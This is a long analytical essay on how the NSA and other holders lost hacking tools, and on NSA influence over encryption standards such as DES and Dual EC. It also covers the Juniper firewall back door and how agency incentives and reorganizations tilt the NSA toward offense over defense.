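The CIA lost a large collection of hacking tools at about the same time. In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing "Vault 7", thousands of pages about them. Joshua Schulte, a CIA software engineer, had copied the files in 2016, and a court later sentenced him to 40 years in prison for this and other crimes. Internal CIA reviewers found that the agency learned of the loss only when WikiLeaks announced it, about a year after the theft, and might still not have known if he had given the files to a foreign government instead. WikiLeaks withheld most of the working code, which is one reason that no attack comparable to WannaCry followed.

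An adversary can also get an exploit without breaking into an agency. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that Buckeye, a group that other researchers link to China, began using versions of NSA tools in March 2016, before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec thought Buckeye might have rebuilt them from network traffic it recorded during an NSA attack. In 2021 another security company, Check Point, reported that a different Chinese group had copied an NSA exploit for Windows by 2014 and used it from 2015 until Microsoft fixed the flaw in March 2017. The American defense contractor Lockheed Martin had reported the attack to Microsoft, which suggests that the group was using the exploit against an American target.

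Neither company could prove how the groups obtained the tools, and both linked the tools to the NSA by similarities in code. If the companies are right, the NSA spent a year or more keeping flaws secret from Microsoft that a Chinese group already had. The former NSA employee had feared this with EternalBlue, and better security at headquarters would not have prevented it.

Private companies also hold exploits for governments. Peter Williams, an Australian who had worked for his country's signals intelligence agency, became an executive at Trenchant, part of the American defense contractor L3Harris. Trenchant sells hacking tools only to the US government and its allies. On 29 October 2025 he pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*. He had sold at least eight exploit components to a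 Russian broker that advertises the Russian government as a customer.

Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer* shows how little the usual protections did to stop Williams. Trenchant kept its code on a network with no connection to the internet, but Williams copied it onto a portable drive. He began selling in April 2022. In October 2024 Trenchant learned that a foreign broker had part of one of its products, and it had Williams oversee the person who ran the inquiry. He signed another contract, for $500,000, in June 2025, shortly before meeting the FBI agents investigating the theft.

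Williams had contracts worth more than $4 million. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. He admitted causing his employer a $35 million loss, which measures the tools' commercial value, not the harm to anyone they were used against. American officials say the broker, Operation Zero, resold some of the tools to at least one other buyer. Williams had noticed a South Korean broker using code he had sold to the Russians, and he kept selling.

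A week after the sentencing, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traced an iPhone exploit kit through three sets of users. The kit contained 23 exploits, which could be combined into five ways of taking over an iPhone running software from 2019 to 2023. In February 2025 Google's researchers saw a customer of a commercial surveillance company using parts of it. That summer a suspected Russian spy group put it on Ukrainian websites to attack selected visitors. By the end of the year criminals operating from China had put it on fake financial websites, where it attacked any vulnerable iPhone that visited and searched the phone for cryptocurrency.

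Coruna's origin is disputed. The security company iVerify attributes the exploit kit to the United States and believes that someone leaked or stole it (*Coruna Exploit*, 2026), though PC Gamer's *iOS exploit kit Coruna* quotes iVerify's researchers as claiming only "some evidence" for this. Google did not name a country, but its researchers noted that the developers wrote their comments in native English and that two of the exploits used the same flaws as Operation Triangulation, a 2023 attack on the Russian security company Kaspersky. Russia blamed the NSA for that attack, and the US government has neither confirmed nor denied it. The shared flaws are weak evidence of a US origin, because Kaspersky had described the attack publicly and others could have learned from it.

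Google's researchers call the route between the three groups "unclear" and suspect a market in second-hand exploits. The timing overlaps with Williams's sales, but Google's account does not connect the two. Whoever built Coruna, it moved from a surveillance customer to ordinary criminals within a year and kept spreading. In November 2026, *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) tied more than 480 advertising domains to a campaign that attacks iPhones with kits from the Coruna family and another called DarkSword. Apple had by then fixed the flaws Coruna exploits, so its victims, like most of WannaCry's, were running out-of-date software.

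### How often does a stockpile leak?

Between 2010 and 2025, at least three American holders of exploits (the NSA, the CIA and Trenchant) lost a substantial part of what they held to a thief or an insider. That is about one loss every five years, but with only three events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one every 25 years to one every two years.

Any one holder's chance of a loss depends on how many holders there are, which is secret. If three organisations held comparable collections throughout those 16 years, each had about a 6% chance of a loss per year, or about 2% if there were ten. The count of losses is probably too low, since it includes only those that became public, and the CIA's might never have come to light without WikiLeaks. It also leaves out copying by targets and treats the NSA's troubles as a single loss. In a separate case, NSA employee Nghia Pho pleaded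 guilty in 2017 to taking classified material home over about five years. According to press reports, Russian hackers obtained some of it from his computer.

However, agencies may have improved. The NSA has had no comparable public leak since 2017, although an agency with a 6% chance of such a leak each year would go nine years without one more than half the time.

A theft risk of 2% to 6% a year can change whether the government should disclose a flaw. The imagined server flaw from earlier is worth $20 million a year to the government, and criminals who obtained it would do $200 million of damage. With RAND's rediscovery rate of 5.7% and no risk of theft, the expected harm is $11.4 million a year, so the government should keep the flaw secret. A 2% chance of theft raises the harm to about $15 million, which is still less than the flaw is worth. A 6% chance raises it to about $23 million,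 so the government should disclose the flaw.

The same calculation favors reporting EternalBlue, though less decisively than the headlines suggest. Suppose the flaw accounted for only a tenth of $10 billion in damage, since NotPetya could also spread in other ways. At a 2% yearly chance of theft, the expected harm was $20 million a year, and at 6% it was $60 million. RAND estimated that keeping a cyber weapon working costs at most $15 million a year, so if the NSA could have replaced EternalBlue at that price, it should have reported the flaw. But the former employees' descriptions suggest that EternalBlue would have been hard to replace, and a tool that opens most of the world's office computers might be worth more than $60 million a year to an intelligence agency. Officials in 2012 also had to judge the possible harm without the example of WannaCry.

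Unlike rediscovery, theft can also expose an agency's whole collection of software flaws at once. If an agency holds 50 flaws and outsiders have a 4% chance of finding each one in a given year, it loses about two a year, and software makers can fix them one at a time. If there is instead a 4% chance each year that a thief takes the whole collection, the average loss is the same, but it loses nothing in most years and all 50 in a bad one. Makers must then write many patches at once, and hospitals must install them while attackers already have working exploits. Holding fewer flaws reduces the damage from a theft even if it does nothing to prevent one.

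The NOBUS judgment doesn't protect against insider theft, because the difficulty of finding a flaw doesn't affect how easily an insider can take it out on a portable drive. The nine questions that Michael Daniel published in 2014 cover how likely someone else is to discover the flaw, but not how likely the government is to lose it.

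## Has the NSA weakened encryption standards it was meant to protect?

The NSA found the Windows flaw behind EternalBlue, which Microsoft's programmers had introduced by accident. An agency that helps write encryption standards could also introduce a weakness on purpose and exploit it later.

An encryption standard is a published method of scrambling information, exact enough that products from different makers can decrypt each other's messages. The NSA's defensive staff advise on these standards because government departments buy products that follow them, and because few other people know as much about breaking ciphers.

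The NSA's record is mixed. In the 1970s the agency helped produce a cipher that resisted an attack the public had not yet discovered, but the cipher's key was short enough for a rich government to find by trial and error. In the 2000s the agency supplied a random-number generator that very probably contained a back door, a hidden way in that a designer builds on purpose.

### A cipher with strong tables and a short key

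In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), invited companies to submit a cipher for sensitive but unclassified data. According to the NSA's declassified history of the period, the first entries were disappointing and the NSA began designing its own cipher. Then Howard Rosenblum, a senior NSA official, discovered that IBM was adapting a cipher it had offered to a bank for cash machines. The NSA gave IBM's project leader, Walter Tuchman, a security clearance and worked on the cipher with him.

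NSA staff disagreed about whether to help. Censors have blacked out much of the history's account of the dispute, but one side argued that securing American communications mattered more in the long run than reading the enemy's. The history traces this view to Frank Rowlett, one of SIGABA's designers. The argument was timely because the agency believed that Soviet listeners were learning about new weapons from American defense contractors' unprotected telephone calls.

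The staff who wanted to help won the argument, and the debate turned to "minimizing the damage". Some hoped that a single influential cipher would drive out its competitors and leave the agency fewer systems to worry about.

Security also depended on the length of the key, the secret string of bits that locks and unlocks a message. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. According to a fuller release of the same history, the NSA tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and the two sides compromised on 56. Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* gives IBM's original length as 112 bits, so accounts differ on how much IBM gave up.

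The NSA also recommended changes to the cipher's S-boxes, eight lookup tables that each turn six bits into four. The tables matter because the rest of the cipher is simple arithmetic that an attacker could undo. According to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, a short history of the project, Tuchman told a public workshop that he had changed the tables to meet a security requirement he had not known about. The government published the tables, but not the reasons for them, and adopted the cipher as the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. Critics suspected that the NSA had hidden a trap door in the tables. A Senate committee investigated that year and cleared the agency, but many academics remained suspicious.

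The critics turned out to be wrong about the tables. Around 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis. The attacker gets a machine to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a known way, then compares the results. The key affects both messages in a pair equally as they enter a table, so it cancels out of the comparison. If a table turns one input difference into the same output difference unusually often, the attacker can follow that pattern through the cipher and work back to the key.

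Coppersmith, who helped design the tables in DES, revealed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that IBM's team had known about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and had designed the tables to resist it. One rule was that, of the 32 possible input pairs with a given difference, no more than eight could produce the same output difference, so an attacker's pattern of differences has at most a one in four chance of surviving each table it passes through. Other rules forced the pattern through at least 1.6 tables per round on average, or about 19 over the 12 rounds that the attacker can't bypass. The chance of surviving all 19 is at most one in 275 billion. Biham and Shamir's best attack required the target to encrypt more than a million gigabytes of messages chosen by the attacker.

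Coppersmith had a personal interest in defending the design, but anyone can check that the published tables obey his rules. It is less clear who deserves the credit, because he wrote that the NSA gave IBM "technical advice", while according to the NSA's history the agency helped strengthen the tables.

After talks with the NSA, IBM kept the rules secret for 20 years, because publishing them would have revealed the attack and the United States would have lost an advantage in codebreaking. In effect, the two organisations had repaired one cipher while keeping a method of attacking many others. In the 1980s the Japanese telephone company NTT designed a cipher called FEAL, and outside researchers broke early versions of it with attacks from the same family.

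The critics were right that the DES key was too short. A 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion possible values. In the 1970s the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two of the standard's leading critics, estimated that a $20 million machine could try them all in a day. Diffie later raised his estimate to $50 million and two days. They thought only organisations like the NSA could afford such a machine, which would have made the short key a NOBUS weakness for a while. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine for about $130,000 that found a key in 4.5 days on average. The same machine would have needed about 25 minutes for a 48-bit key, the length the NSA had wanted, and more than three years for a 64-bit one.

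It is not publicly known whether the NSA built such a machine in the 1970s, though its preference for 48 bits is hard to explain on defensive grounds. Still, the agency didn't hide the weakness, since the length of the DES key was public. Cautious users could encrypt three times with different keys. The bureau knew about this remedy but did not stress it in its public replies to critics.

The compromise on DES that suited the NSA in the 1970s became very hard to undo. The agency proposed a stronger replacement in 1987, but the banks had spent heavily on DES and asked to keep it. By 1994, according to the NSA's history, 1,952 products in 33 countries used the cipher.

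### How a random-number generator can hide a back door

NIST chose the successor to DES through an open contest in the late 1990s. It received 21 entries, published the ones that qualified and invited anyone to attack them. Over the same years, federal employees were drafting standards for generating random numbers much less openly.

Computers need numbers that nobody can guess, mainly to use as keys. A random-number generator produces them by stretching a little true randomness, for example from electrical noise, into a long stream. The generator keeps a secret internal number, called its state, which changes after each output. Someone who learns the state can calculate every later output, and so any keys made from it, without breaking a cipher. According to *Verified Correctness and Security of mbedTLS HMAC-DRBG* (2017), testers who see only a generator's output may be unable to tell that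 someone has compromised it.

Work on the new standards began around 1998 in a banking standards group whose documents were not public, according to *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, a set of slides from December 2013 by the NIST cryptographer John Kelsey. Kelsey, who joined the project in 2003, recalled that staff from NIST and the NSA did most of the work, with some help from Canada's signals intelligence agency. In 2006 NIST published a standard containing four generators. The NSA had designed one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, usually called Dual EC.

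Dual EC uses two published constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve. In simplified form, if the current state is *s*, the generator outputs *s* × Q and then replaces the state with *s* × P. Suppose that whoever chose the constants knows a secret number *e* for which P = *e* × Q. Then

*e* × (*s* × Q) = *s* × (*e* × Q) = *s* × P

Anyone who knows *e* can multiply an output by *e* to get the generator's next state. In ordinary numbers, if Q is 5 and P is 15, then *e* is 3. A state of 7 gives an output of 35 and a next state of 105. An eavesdropper who sees 35 and knows *e* multiplies by 3 and also gets 105. With ordinary numbers, anybody could find *e* by dividing 15 by 5. On an elliptic curve that division is impractical, as it is for the keys in digital certificates, so *e* stays secret with the person who chose the points.

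In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Shumow and Ferguson, described the problem at a cryptography conference. Their *On the Possibility of a Back Door* also showed that the generator's one apparent safeguard did little. Dual EC discards 16 bits of each output, so an eavesdropper must try 65,536 possibilities. About half of these fit the curve, and a few more bytes of output are enough to pick out the right one. They could not test NIST's constants without knowing *e*, so they made their own Q. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the state.

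Shumow and Ferguson argued that outsiders didn't know how the designers of Dual_EC_DRBG had chosen Q, and so couldn't know whether the designers held the secret number. They did not accuse NIST of planting a back door. They suggested discarding about half of each output, so that with a 256-bit curve an attacker would have 2¹²⁸ possibilities to try, far too many for any computer. They also suggested giving each copy of the generator its own random Q.

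NIST had already heard the warning. Kelsey wrote that someone had raised the issue at a meeting of the banking group, but it "didn't seem like a real threat". The obvious remedy was to generate new constants in a way outsiders could verify. But at least one company had already built a product with the originals, so the standard kept them but allowed companies to generate their own. As far as Kelsey knew in 2013, nobody had used the verifiable method to do so.

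Security experts outside the government saw no good reason to use Dual EC. In Wired's *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2007), Schneier wrote that it was too slow for anyone to choose willingly and that swapping one generator for another was easy, and he advised readers to avoid it. But in 2004, two years before NIST published the standard, the company RSA had made it the default in BSAFE, a toolkit that other companies used to add encryption to their products.

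### What the Snowden documents added

In September 2013 newspapers reported, citing documents leaked by Snowden, that the NSA ran a program called Bullrun to defeat encryption, partly by influencing standards. The New York Times reported that internal memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness in Dual EC, a random number generator. NIST advised everyone to stop using the generator, acknowledging that the standard had never described where the default points came from, and dropped it from the standard in 2014. RSA, which had made Dual EC its default, also told its customers to stop using it.

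In December 2013, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default generator in BSAFE. RSA denied ever agreeing to weaken its products but would not discuss the details of its contracts. The reported payment helps explain why a security company chose a slow generator, but it doesn't prove that RSA knew of a back door, since the company may have trusted the NSA's advice.

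Experts differ in how confidently they say the NSA planted the back door on purpose. *Applications of Certified Randomness* (2025) says the leaks "confirmed" it, Kelsey wrote that the news reports "strongly" suggested it, and *Verified Correctness* describes the NSA's role as "alleged".

The documented facts are that the NSA's designers supplied P and Q, that anyone who held *e* could predict the output, and that the agency kept supporting the generator after 2007. The claim that someone at the NSA kept *e* and used it is an inference. Publishing *e* would settle whether it existed in the agency's files, but nobody has done so, and the public has not seen the memos in full.

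The inference is still strong. Any innocent explanation has to account for why the agency promoted a slow generator that few engineers wanted, why the standard kept constants of unknown origin after two warnings, and why the agency reportedly paid a company to use the generator.

The NSA has neither confirmed nor refuted the charge in detail. *Randomness Concerns When Deploying Differential Privacy* (2020) records that in a 2015 article the agency's director of research called its "failure to drop support" for Dual EC after 2007 "regrettable". His apology covers the years after the warning, not how the designers chose the points.

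How much damage Dual EC did is uncertain. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) wrongly states that the back door was in the default generator for all encryption between 2006 and 2013. Dual EC was one of four approved generators, and *A kilobit hidden SNFS discrete logarithm computation* (2016) describes it as rarely used. A Juniper Networks firewall was one of the few products that used it.

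### Juniper's firewalls

Juniper, an American maker of network equipment, put Dual EC in its NetScreen firewalls, which also ran virtual private networks for companies and governments. The company replaced the standard's constants with its own, so the NSA's secret number, if there was one, would not have worked on these devices.

In December 2015 Juniper announced that someone had altered the firewalls' source code without permission, replacing the curve point Q with a different one. An intruder can create a private back door by choosing a secret number and then calculating a Q to match it. According to *Verified Correctness*, unauthorized parties exploited the change from 2012 to 2015 to decrypt traffic passively. They could record encrypted traffic and read it later without touching the firewall again. No government has publicly named the intruder.

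The Juniper intrusion counts against the belief that only a back door's designer can use it. Nobody is known to have worked out the NSA's secret number, but the intruder didn't need it. Juniper's firewalls already contained a random number generator that could hold a back door, and the intruder took it over by changing one constant. An engineer reading the code would have seen only one long, unexplained number in place of another.

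If Juniper had used a sound generator instead of Dual EC, an intruder would have had to change much more code to replace it with a bad one, at a greater risk of discovery. A defender of the NSA could answer that an intruder who can rewrite a company's source code can add almost any weakness. That is partly true, since Juniper disclosed at the same time that someone had added a hidden password to the firewalls, which had nothing to do with Dual EC. Juniper was also responsible for choosing the generator, although it would have had little reason to consider Dual EC without the standard.

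A designer's secret number can also leak. The one for Dual EC would have at most 78 digits, so an insider could copy it by hand. Anyone who stole it could decrypt traffic recorded years earlier, and no patch could prevent that. After the thefts from the NSA and the CIA, officials could hardly rule out such a theft.

The review board for software flaws would probably never have discussed Dual EC, because the possible back door was already public when the 2010 policy took effect. In addition, the rules concern flaws the government discovers, and it is unclear how they would apply to one it designed.

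### Trust in the agency's later advice

In December 2013 the President's Review Group recommended that the government support encryption standards and not undermine them. The group also said it knew of no weakness the government had created in widely available commercial software that exposed users to criminals or foreign governments. Juniper's announcement two years later showed how a third party could exploit a generator the NSA had designed, though it does not directly contradict the group, because Juniper had used its own constants.

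Outsiders had almost the same evidence about DES in 1977 as about Dual EC in 2006. Both standards contained unexplained numbers that the NSA had influenced. The suspicions about the tables in DES were wrong, but users probably should not have trusted the constants in Dual EC. The answer took 17 years to come out for DES and seven for Dual EC. An adviser's good record on one standard is therefore weak evidence about the next, and users need a way to check the numbers for themselves.

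The same doubt applies to other constants, including the large prime numbers used in another NIST standard, the Digital Signature Algorithm. *A kilobit hidden SNFS discrete logarithm computation* describes a 1,024-bit prime that looked random but had a hidden structure, or trapdoor. The researchers who built it used that structure to break it in a little over two months on a university's computers. Designers can guard against this by publishing the seed, the starting value from which they generated a prime, so that others can repeat the calculation, but the researchers noted that people seldom do. Without the seed, users can't tell whether a prime has a trapdoor, though the paper doesn't show that any prime in use has one.

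The NSA has lost influence over encryption standards as a result. In 2017 Reuters reported that experts from several countries, including close American allies, were opposing Simon and Speck, two ciphers the agency had proposed as international standards. Some of the experts cited Dual EC. The agency withdrew the weaker versions, but the standards committee still declined to adopt the ciphers in 2018. Nobody has shown that either contains a back door. If they are sound, distrust over Dual EC, a generator that few products had used, deprived the public of two useful ciphers for small devices.

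## Why might an agency with both missions favor offense?

The NSA's leaders might have cared a good deal about defense and still kept EternalBlue secret and continued to support Dual EC. Economists have shown how an organisation can neglect one of its two jobs because the results of the other are easier to see, even when its staff value both equally.

### A model of two jobs

Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) models an employer who gives one worker several tasks but can measure some results better than others. One of its examples is the dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Similarly, factory workers paid by the piece may make more pieces and stop looking after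 the machines.

In the main version of the model, the worker's costs depend on the total attention given to all the tasks, so a higher reward for one task draws attention from the others. In a simple example with invented numbers, an NSA specialist has ten units of attention to divide between spying and defending. Each job is worth the square root of the attention it gets, so each added unit does less good than the one before. The specialist wants what is best for the country and, left alone, spends five units on each job, for a total value of 2 × √5, or about 4.5.

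Managers can count stolen documents but not prevented break-ins, so they add a bonus worth a third of a point for each unit spent on spying. The specialist now does best by spending nine units on spying and one on defense. The country gets √9 + √1 = 4, about 11% less than before, even though the specialist shares its aims.

Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the rewards should be for any task that competes with it. Sometimes the employer should pay a fixed wage and ignore the measurements. If the employer can divide the work, they recommend giving one worker the easily measured tasks, with strong rewards, and another worker the rest, with weaker rewards.

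Government salaries are mostly fixed, but the problem remains because Congress and the president also reward whole agencies with bigger budgets and wider powers, and punish them with unpleasant hearings. In *Too Many Things to Do*, Biber (2009) applied the theory to these agency-wide incentives and predicted that an agency will fall short on a goal that is hard to measure and conflicts with one that is easy to measure. This can happen even if the agency wants exactly what Congress wants, because Congress can't be sure of that and has to judge by what it sees.

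Biber's main case is the US Forest Service. Laws passed in 1960 and 1976 required it to look after wildlife, recreation and scenery as well as timber. Timber is easy to count, and clear-cutting a hillside destroys it as wilderness. The service kept raising its timber harvest through the 1980s and was slow to collect information about the spotted owls in the old forests it was logging. President Reagan and the congressional committees that set the budget were also pressing for more timber, so the case isn't a clean test of the theory.

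An agency could stop neglecting a goal by finding better ways to measure it. Biber gives several reasons why many don't. They can't match private salaries, so they recruit people who are drawn to one particular mission. They hire from one profession, whose outlook then spreads through the agency. They also keep habits from the time when they had fewer goals. The first reason fits the NSA well, since it can offer recruits the chance to break into foreign networks legally, which no technology company can. Intelligence agencies also don't record how many of the flaws they disclose ever get patched, much as the owls went uncounted.

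### What a president can see

An agency with both missions might favor offense because its successes are easier to show. An intelligence officer can put a foreign minister's stolen letter on the president's desk. A defender who gets a flaw patched can show the patch, but not the attack it prevented.

Even good statistics would not readily show the benefit of defensive work. Suppose hospitals suffer an average of ten serious computer break-ins a year, and the NSA's reports to software makers cut that to eight. Because the number varies by chance, hospitals would still suffer ten or more in over a quarter of the years that followed. Clearly distinguishing the improvement from chance would take about 18 years of records before the change and another 18 after it. Even then, hospital managers could attribute the drop to the better firewalls they had bought.

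Defense becomes visible mainly when it fails. In a 2016 briefing covered in CyberScoop's *NSA seeks to reassure on merging cyber defense, offense*, Curtis Dukes, who ran the NSA's defensive directorate, said his staff had helped respond to every major cyber incident of the previous 24 months. His examples were intrusions into the government's personnel records and the email systems of the State Department, the president's executive office and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. His staff may have done excellent work, but in every example foreign spies had already gotten in.

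Secrecy adds to the imbalance. The president and the intelligence committees can read intelligence gathered through a retained flaw, while the people at risk from it don't know it exists. If the flaw leaks, the agency may never have to answer for it in public. Gaudion (2024), in *Auditing the Government's Vulnerability Stockpile*, notes that no part of the US government has officially acknowledged its role in developing or using EternalBlue. She proposes that the intelligence community's inspector general audit the stockpile, which would give someone with access to the files a reason to look at the harms as well as the benefits.

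The NSA's customers may also lead it to favor offense. The president, the military and senior diplomats use its intelligence, and some of them also choose its director and shape its budget. Fixing a flaw in server software mostly helps hospitals, companies and private individuals, who have no comparable influence. The military is an exception because it runs much of the same commercial software and needs it to be secure. That need probably explains some of the agency's disclosures of flaws, but it protects the public only when the military and the public use the same products.

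Career paths probably reinforce the preference for offense. The defensive directorate had about 3,000 people in early 2016, according to FCW's *NSA's Information Assurance Directorate at a crossroads* (2016). The Washington Post reported that the spying side had about eight times as many, while historian Matthew Aid told CyberScoop it was about double the size. If the agency promoted from each side in proportion to its numbers, people from the spying side would hold eight of every nine senior posts by the Post's figure and two of every three by Aid's. The NSA doesn't publish promotions by directorate, so outsiders can't check whether defenders do better or worse than that.

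### Moving the defenders, on paper

In 2013 the President's Review Group, whose five members included a former acting director of the CIA, feared that NSA staff who had found a way into a system would be reluctant to see it patched. The group also noted that a successful intrusion produces intelligence "visible to senior management", while steady defensive work offers fewer chances for dramatic success. Outside experts had told the group that they doubted the NSA's commitment to defense. emptywheel's *NSA Reorganizing in Manner that Directly Conflicts with President's Review Group Recommendation* (2016), a post on a national security blog, reproduces the group's reasoning.

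The group wanted the defensive directorate to become a separate agency inside the Department of Defense, which is close to what Holmstrom and Milgrom would advise. It thought the directorate could ideally form the core of Homeland Security's cyber work, but it expected Congress to resist moving the money out of the defense budget. It also wanted to end the dual hat and let civilians run the NSA, according to the White House's *Liberty and Security in a Changing World* (2013), the official summary of its report.

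President Obama did neither of the first two things. Before the group had published its report, his staff announced that one officer would keep running both the NSA and Cyber Command. He instead chose another remedy on Biber's list, having other agencies watch the one that makes the decisions. After the White House took over the review of software flaws, a former official told Reuters that Homeland Security was often the most vigorous "dove" in the discussions. But the department has only one voice on the board and no veto.

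The NSA then moved in the opposite direction from the group's advice. In February 2016 it announced a reorganization called NSA21, which merged the spying and defensive directorates into a single Directorate of Operations. Critics feared that the larger side would absorb the smaller one. Chris Inglis, the former deputy director, told CyberScoop that this was a fair concern, but he thought the merger was imperative because friends and adversaries now shared one global network. He argued that it would make the spying staff accountable for the success of defense as well as their own. Aid thought the defensive directorate was "being demoted".

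The theory supports Aid's view. A manager who is responsible for two results but can demonstrate only one has a reason to concentrate on that one. Inglis was relying on leaders who would make defense "job one" anyway. Such leaders may exist, but an agency's structure can't guarantee that it will have them.

Three years later the NSA partly reversed the merger. In October 2019 its director, General Paul Nakasone, launched a Cybersecurity Directorate led by Anne Neuberger. This looks like an admission that defense had lost ground, though the agency didn't describe it that way. It said the directorate would bring foreign intelligence and cyberdefense together, so that defenders could act on what the spies learned. The directorate was still inside the NSA, so the conflict of interest the review group had identified remained.

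A third reorganization is now under way. Matishak (2026), in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, reports that the director, General Joshua Rudd, will replace the existing directorates with centers for China, cybersecurity, artificial intelligence, combat support and global intelligence. Matishak's sources say the aim is to get intelligence to battlefields faster. Infobae's *La Agencia de Seguridad Nacional de Estados Unidos inicia una histórica reestructuración* (2026), a Spanish version of a Washington Post report, says the new centers might instead sit on top of the existing directorates.

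Defense keeps a senior advocate under this plan. A former official told the Post that the head of the cybersecurity center will have roughly the authority of a deputy director. But three of the other four centers mainly produce or deliver intelligence, and the fate of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, through which the NSA works with companies, is unclear. Tailored Access Operations (TAO), the agency's elite hacking unit, goes to global intelligence. Rudd re-formed the unit this year, after the NSA retired its name in 2016 and spread its staff around the agency.

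It is too early to judge the result. The Daily Beast's *Trump's Spy Agency 'Begging' Ex-Staff to Return Amid Massive Overhaul* reports that officials hope for full operation by January 2027, and that a former official said the 2016 reorganization remains unfinished. In *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is 'probably needed'* (Otto, 2026), Nakasone supports the change, which may eliminate the directorate he created, but warns that it depends on execution and on a workforce under growing pressure from retirements.

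### Two jobs for one general

The dual hat gives the head of the NSA a second reason to value secret flaws. As director of the NSA, Rudd answers to the Director of National Intelligence, who wants the information these flaws provide. He also heads Cyber Command and answers to the Secretary of Defense for military operations that may need the same flaws.

At a congressional hearing covered by Air & Space Forces Magazine, three retired officials argued for separate leaders: James Clapper, a former Director of National Intelligence; Admiral James Stavridis; and Michael Hayden, a former NSA director. Stavridis said that "the jobs are too big" and that the missions are different. But a 2022 review led by General Joseph Dunford, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs, found that having one leader had substantial benefits. A single commander can quickly decide whether to keep watching an enemy's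 network or to disrupt it.

Giving the NSA and Cyber Command separate leaders would do less for the public than supporters sometimes suggest. Spies and military operators do have conflicting interests, because an attack that shuts down a machine may reveal the flaw the spies were using. Separate leaders might argue about that more openly, but neither would gain by telling the software maker about the flaw. A full-time NSA director would have one fewer reason to keep flaws secret, but would still run both spying and defense. The review group wanted to remove that conflict by moving the defenders out of the agency.

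There was no sign in early October 2026 that a split was close. Matishak reports that the effect of the reorganization on the relationship is unclear. Cyber Command has meanwhile created career tracks and units for particular missions under a plan unveiled in November 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Sutton*. If the military gives defenders their own track and promotes people from it, the change could help them, because they would no longer need an attacker's record to compete for promotion.

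### Where the money goes

According to the Washington Post, the budget that Snowden leaked in 2013 included $652 million for GENIE, an offensive NSA program that planted hidden software in foreign computers and networks. Another program had about $255 million to influence the design of commercial products so that the NSA could exploit them. Both amounts were much larger than the $25.1 million for buying flaws.

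But the leaked budget can't show the balance between offense and defense, because it covered the $52.6 billion National Intelligence Program, while a separate Pentagon account funded much of the NSA's defensive work. Even the category that sounds most defensive is ambiguous. The Post described about 8% of the total as money to "conduct cyber operations", while Reuters described what appears to be the same 8% as money for enhanced cybersecurity.

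Reuters reported a more direct figure in March 2017, when senior intelligence officials said that about 90% of federal spending on cyber programs went to offense. Richard Ledgett, the NSA's retiring deputy director, confirmed the figure and agreed that it was lopsided. People still quote it, but Reuters published no calculation, and its definition of offense included listening to communications, which is most of what a signals intelligence agency does.

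The 90% figure for offense can't be right if the other 10% includes everything the government spends on protecting computers. President Obama had requested about $19 billion for cybersecurity in fiscal 2017. If that were the 10%, offense would be $171 billion, more than twice the entire US intelligence budget that year, which was about $73 billion. If the officials counted only something like the $1.5 billion that Reuters gave for Homeland Security's cyber defense, offense would be $13.5 billion, which is plausible for the NSA and its partners. So the officials probably compared the cost of spying with only a small part of defense spending. Ledgett's admission that the balance was wrong is better evidence than the 90% figure, because he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the imbalance.

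Recent budgets point toward offense, though the public figures are incomplete. A law passed in July 2025 gave the Pentagon $1 billion for offensive cyber operations, mainly directed at the Pacific. The same year, the administration asked Congress to cut almost $500 million from the budget of just under $3 billion at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps protect hospitals, utilities and government offices. CISA also lost about a third of its staff in 2025. One former official told the Post that TAO will get a significant increase in the fiscal year that began on 1 October 2026, but no amount is public. Officials had also previewed a strategy emphasising offensive operations, according to *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

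The Pentagon's published budget requests are more balanced. For fiscal 2025 it requested about $14.5 billion for cyber activities, roughly half of it to protect its own networks. This fits the point about customers, since the military is the defensive customer with the most influence over the budget.

The cuts to CISA pose a different problem for the theory, because CISA has no spying mission and so no internal conflict could have caused them. Political anger at its past work on election misinformation explains part of the cuts. But the cuts also suggest that presidents and Congress undervalue defense for the same reason an agency's managers might, which is that they can't see attacks that didn't happen. Moving the defenders to a separate agency would protect them from competition with the spies, but presidents and Congress could still undervalue their work.

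### What the NSA has given defenders

The NSA has also done a good deal for public security. In December 2000 it released Security-Enhanced Linux (SELinux), a set of changes to the free operating system Linux. On an ordinary system, an attacker who takes over a program can usually do whatever the user running it could. SELinux labels programs and files and permits only the actions that a written policy allows, so an attacker who takes over a web server may still be unable to read other files on the same machine. Linux's developers adopted it in 2003, and Google later built it into Android.

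SELinux is strong evidence against the simple claim that the NSA favors offense. It has made a very large number of phones and servers harder to break into, including many the agency must want to enter, and the NSA can't withdraw it.

Ghidra is weaker evidence. The NSA released the program in March 2019 to help people work out what software does when they have only its machine code, which computers can run but people can hardly read. Defenders use it to take apart malicious code, but attackers can also use it to look for flaws. The NSA lost no ability of its own by sharing it, and may have gained recruits who already knew its tools.

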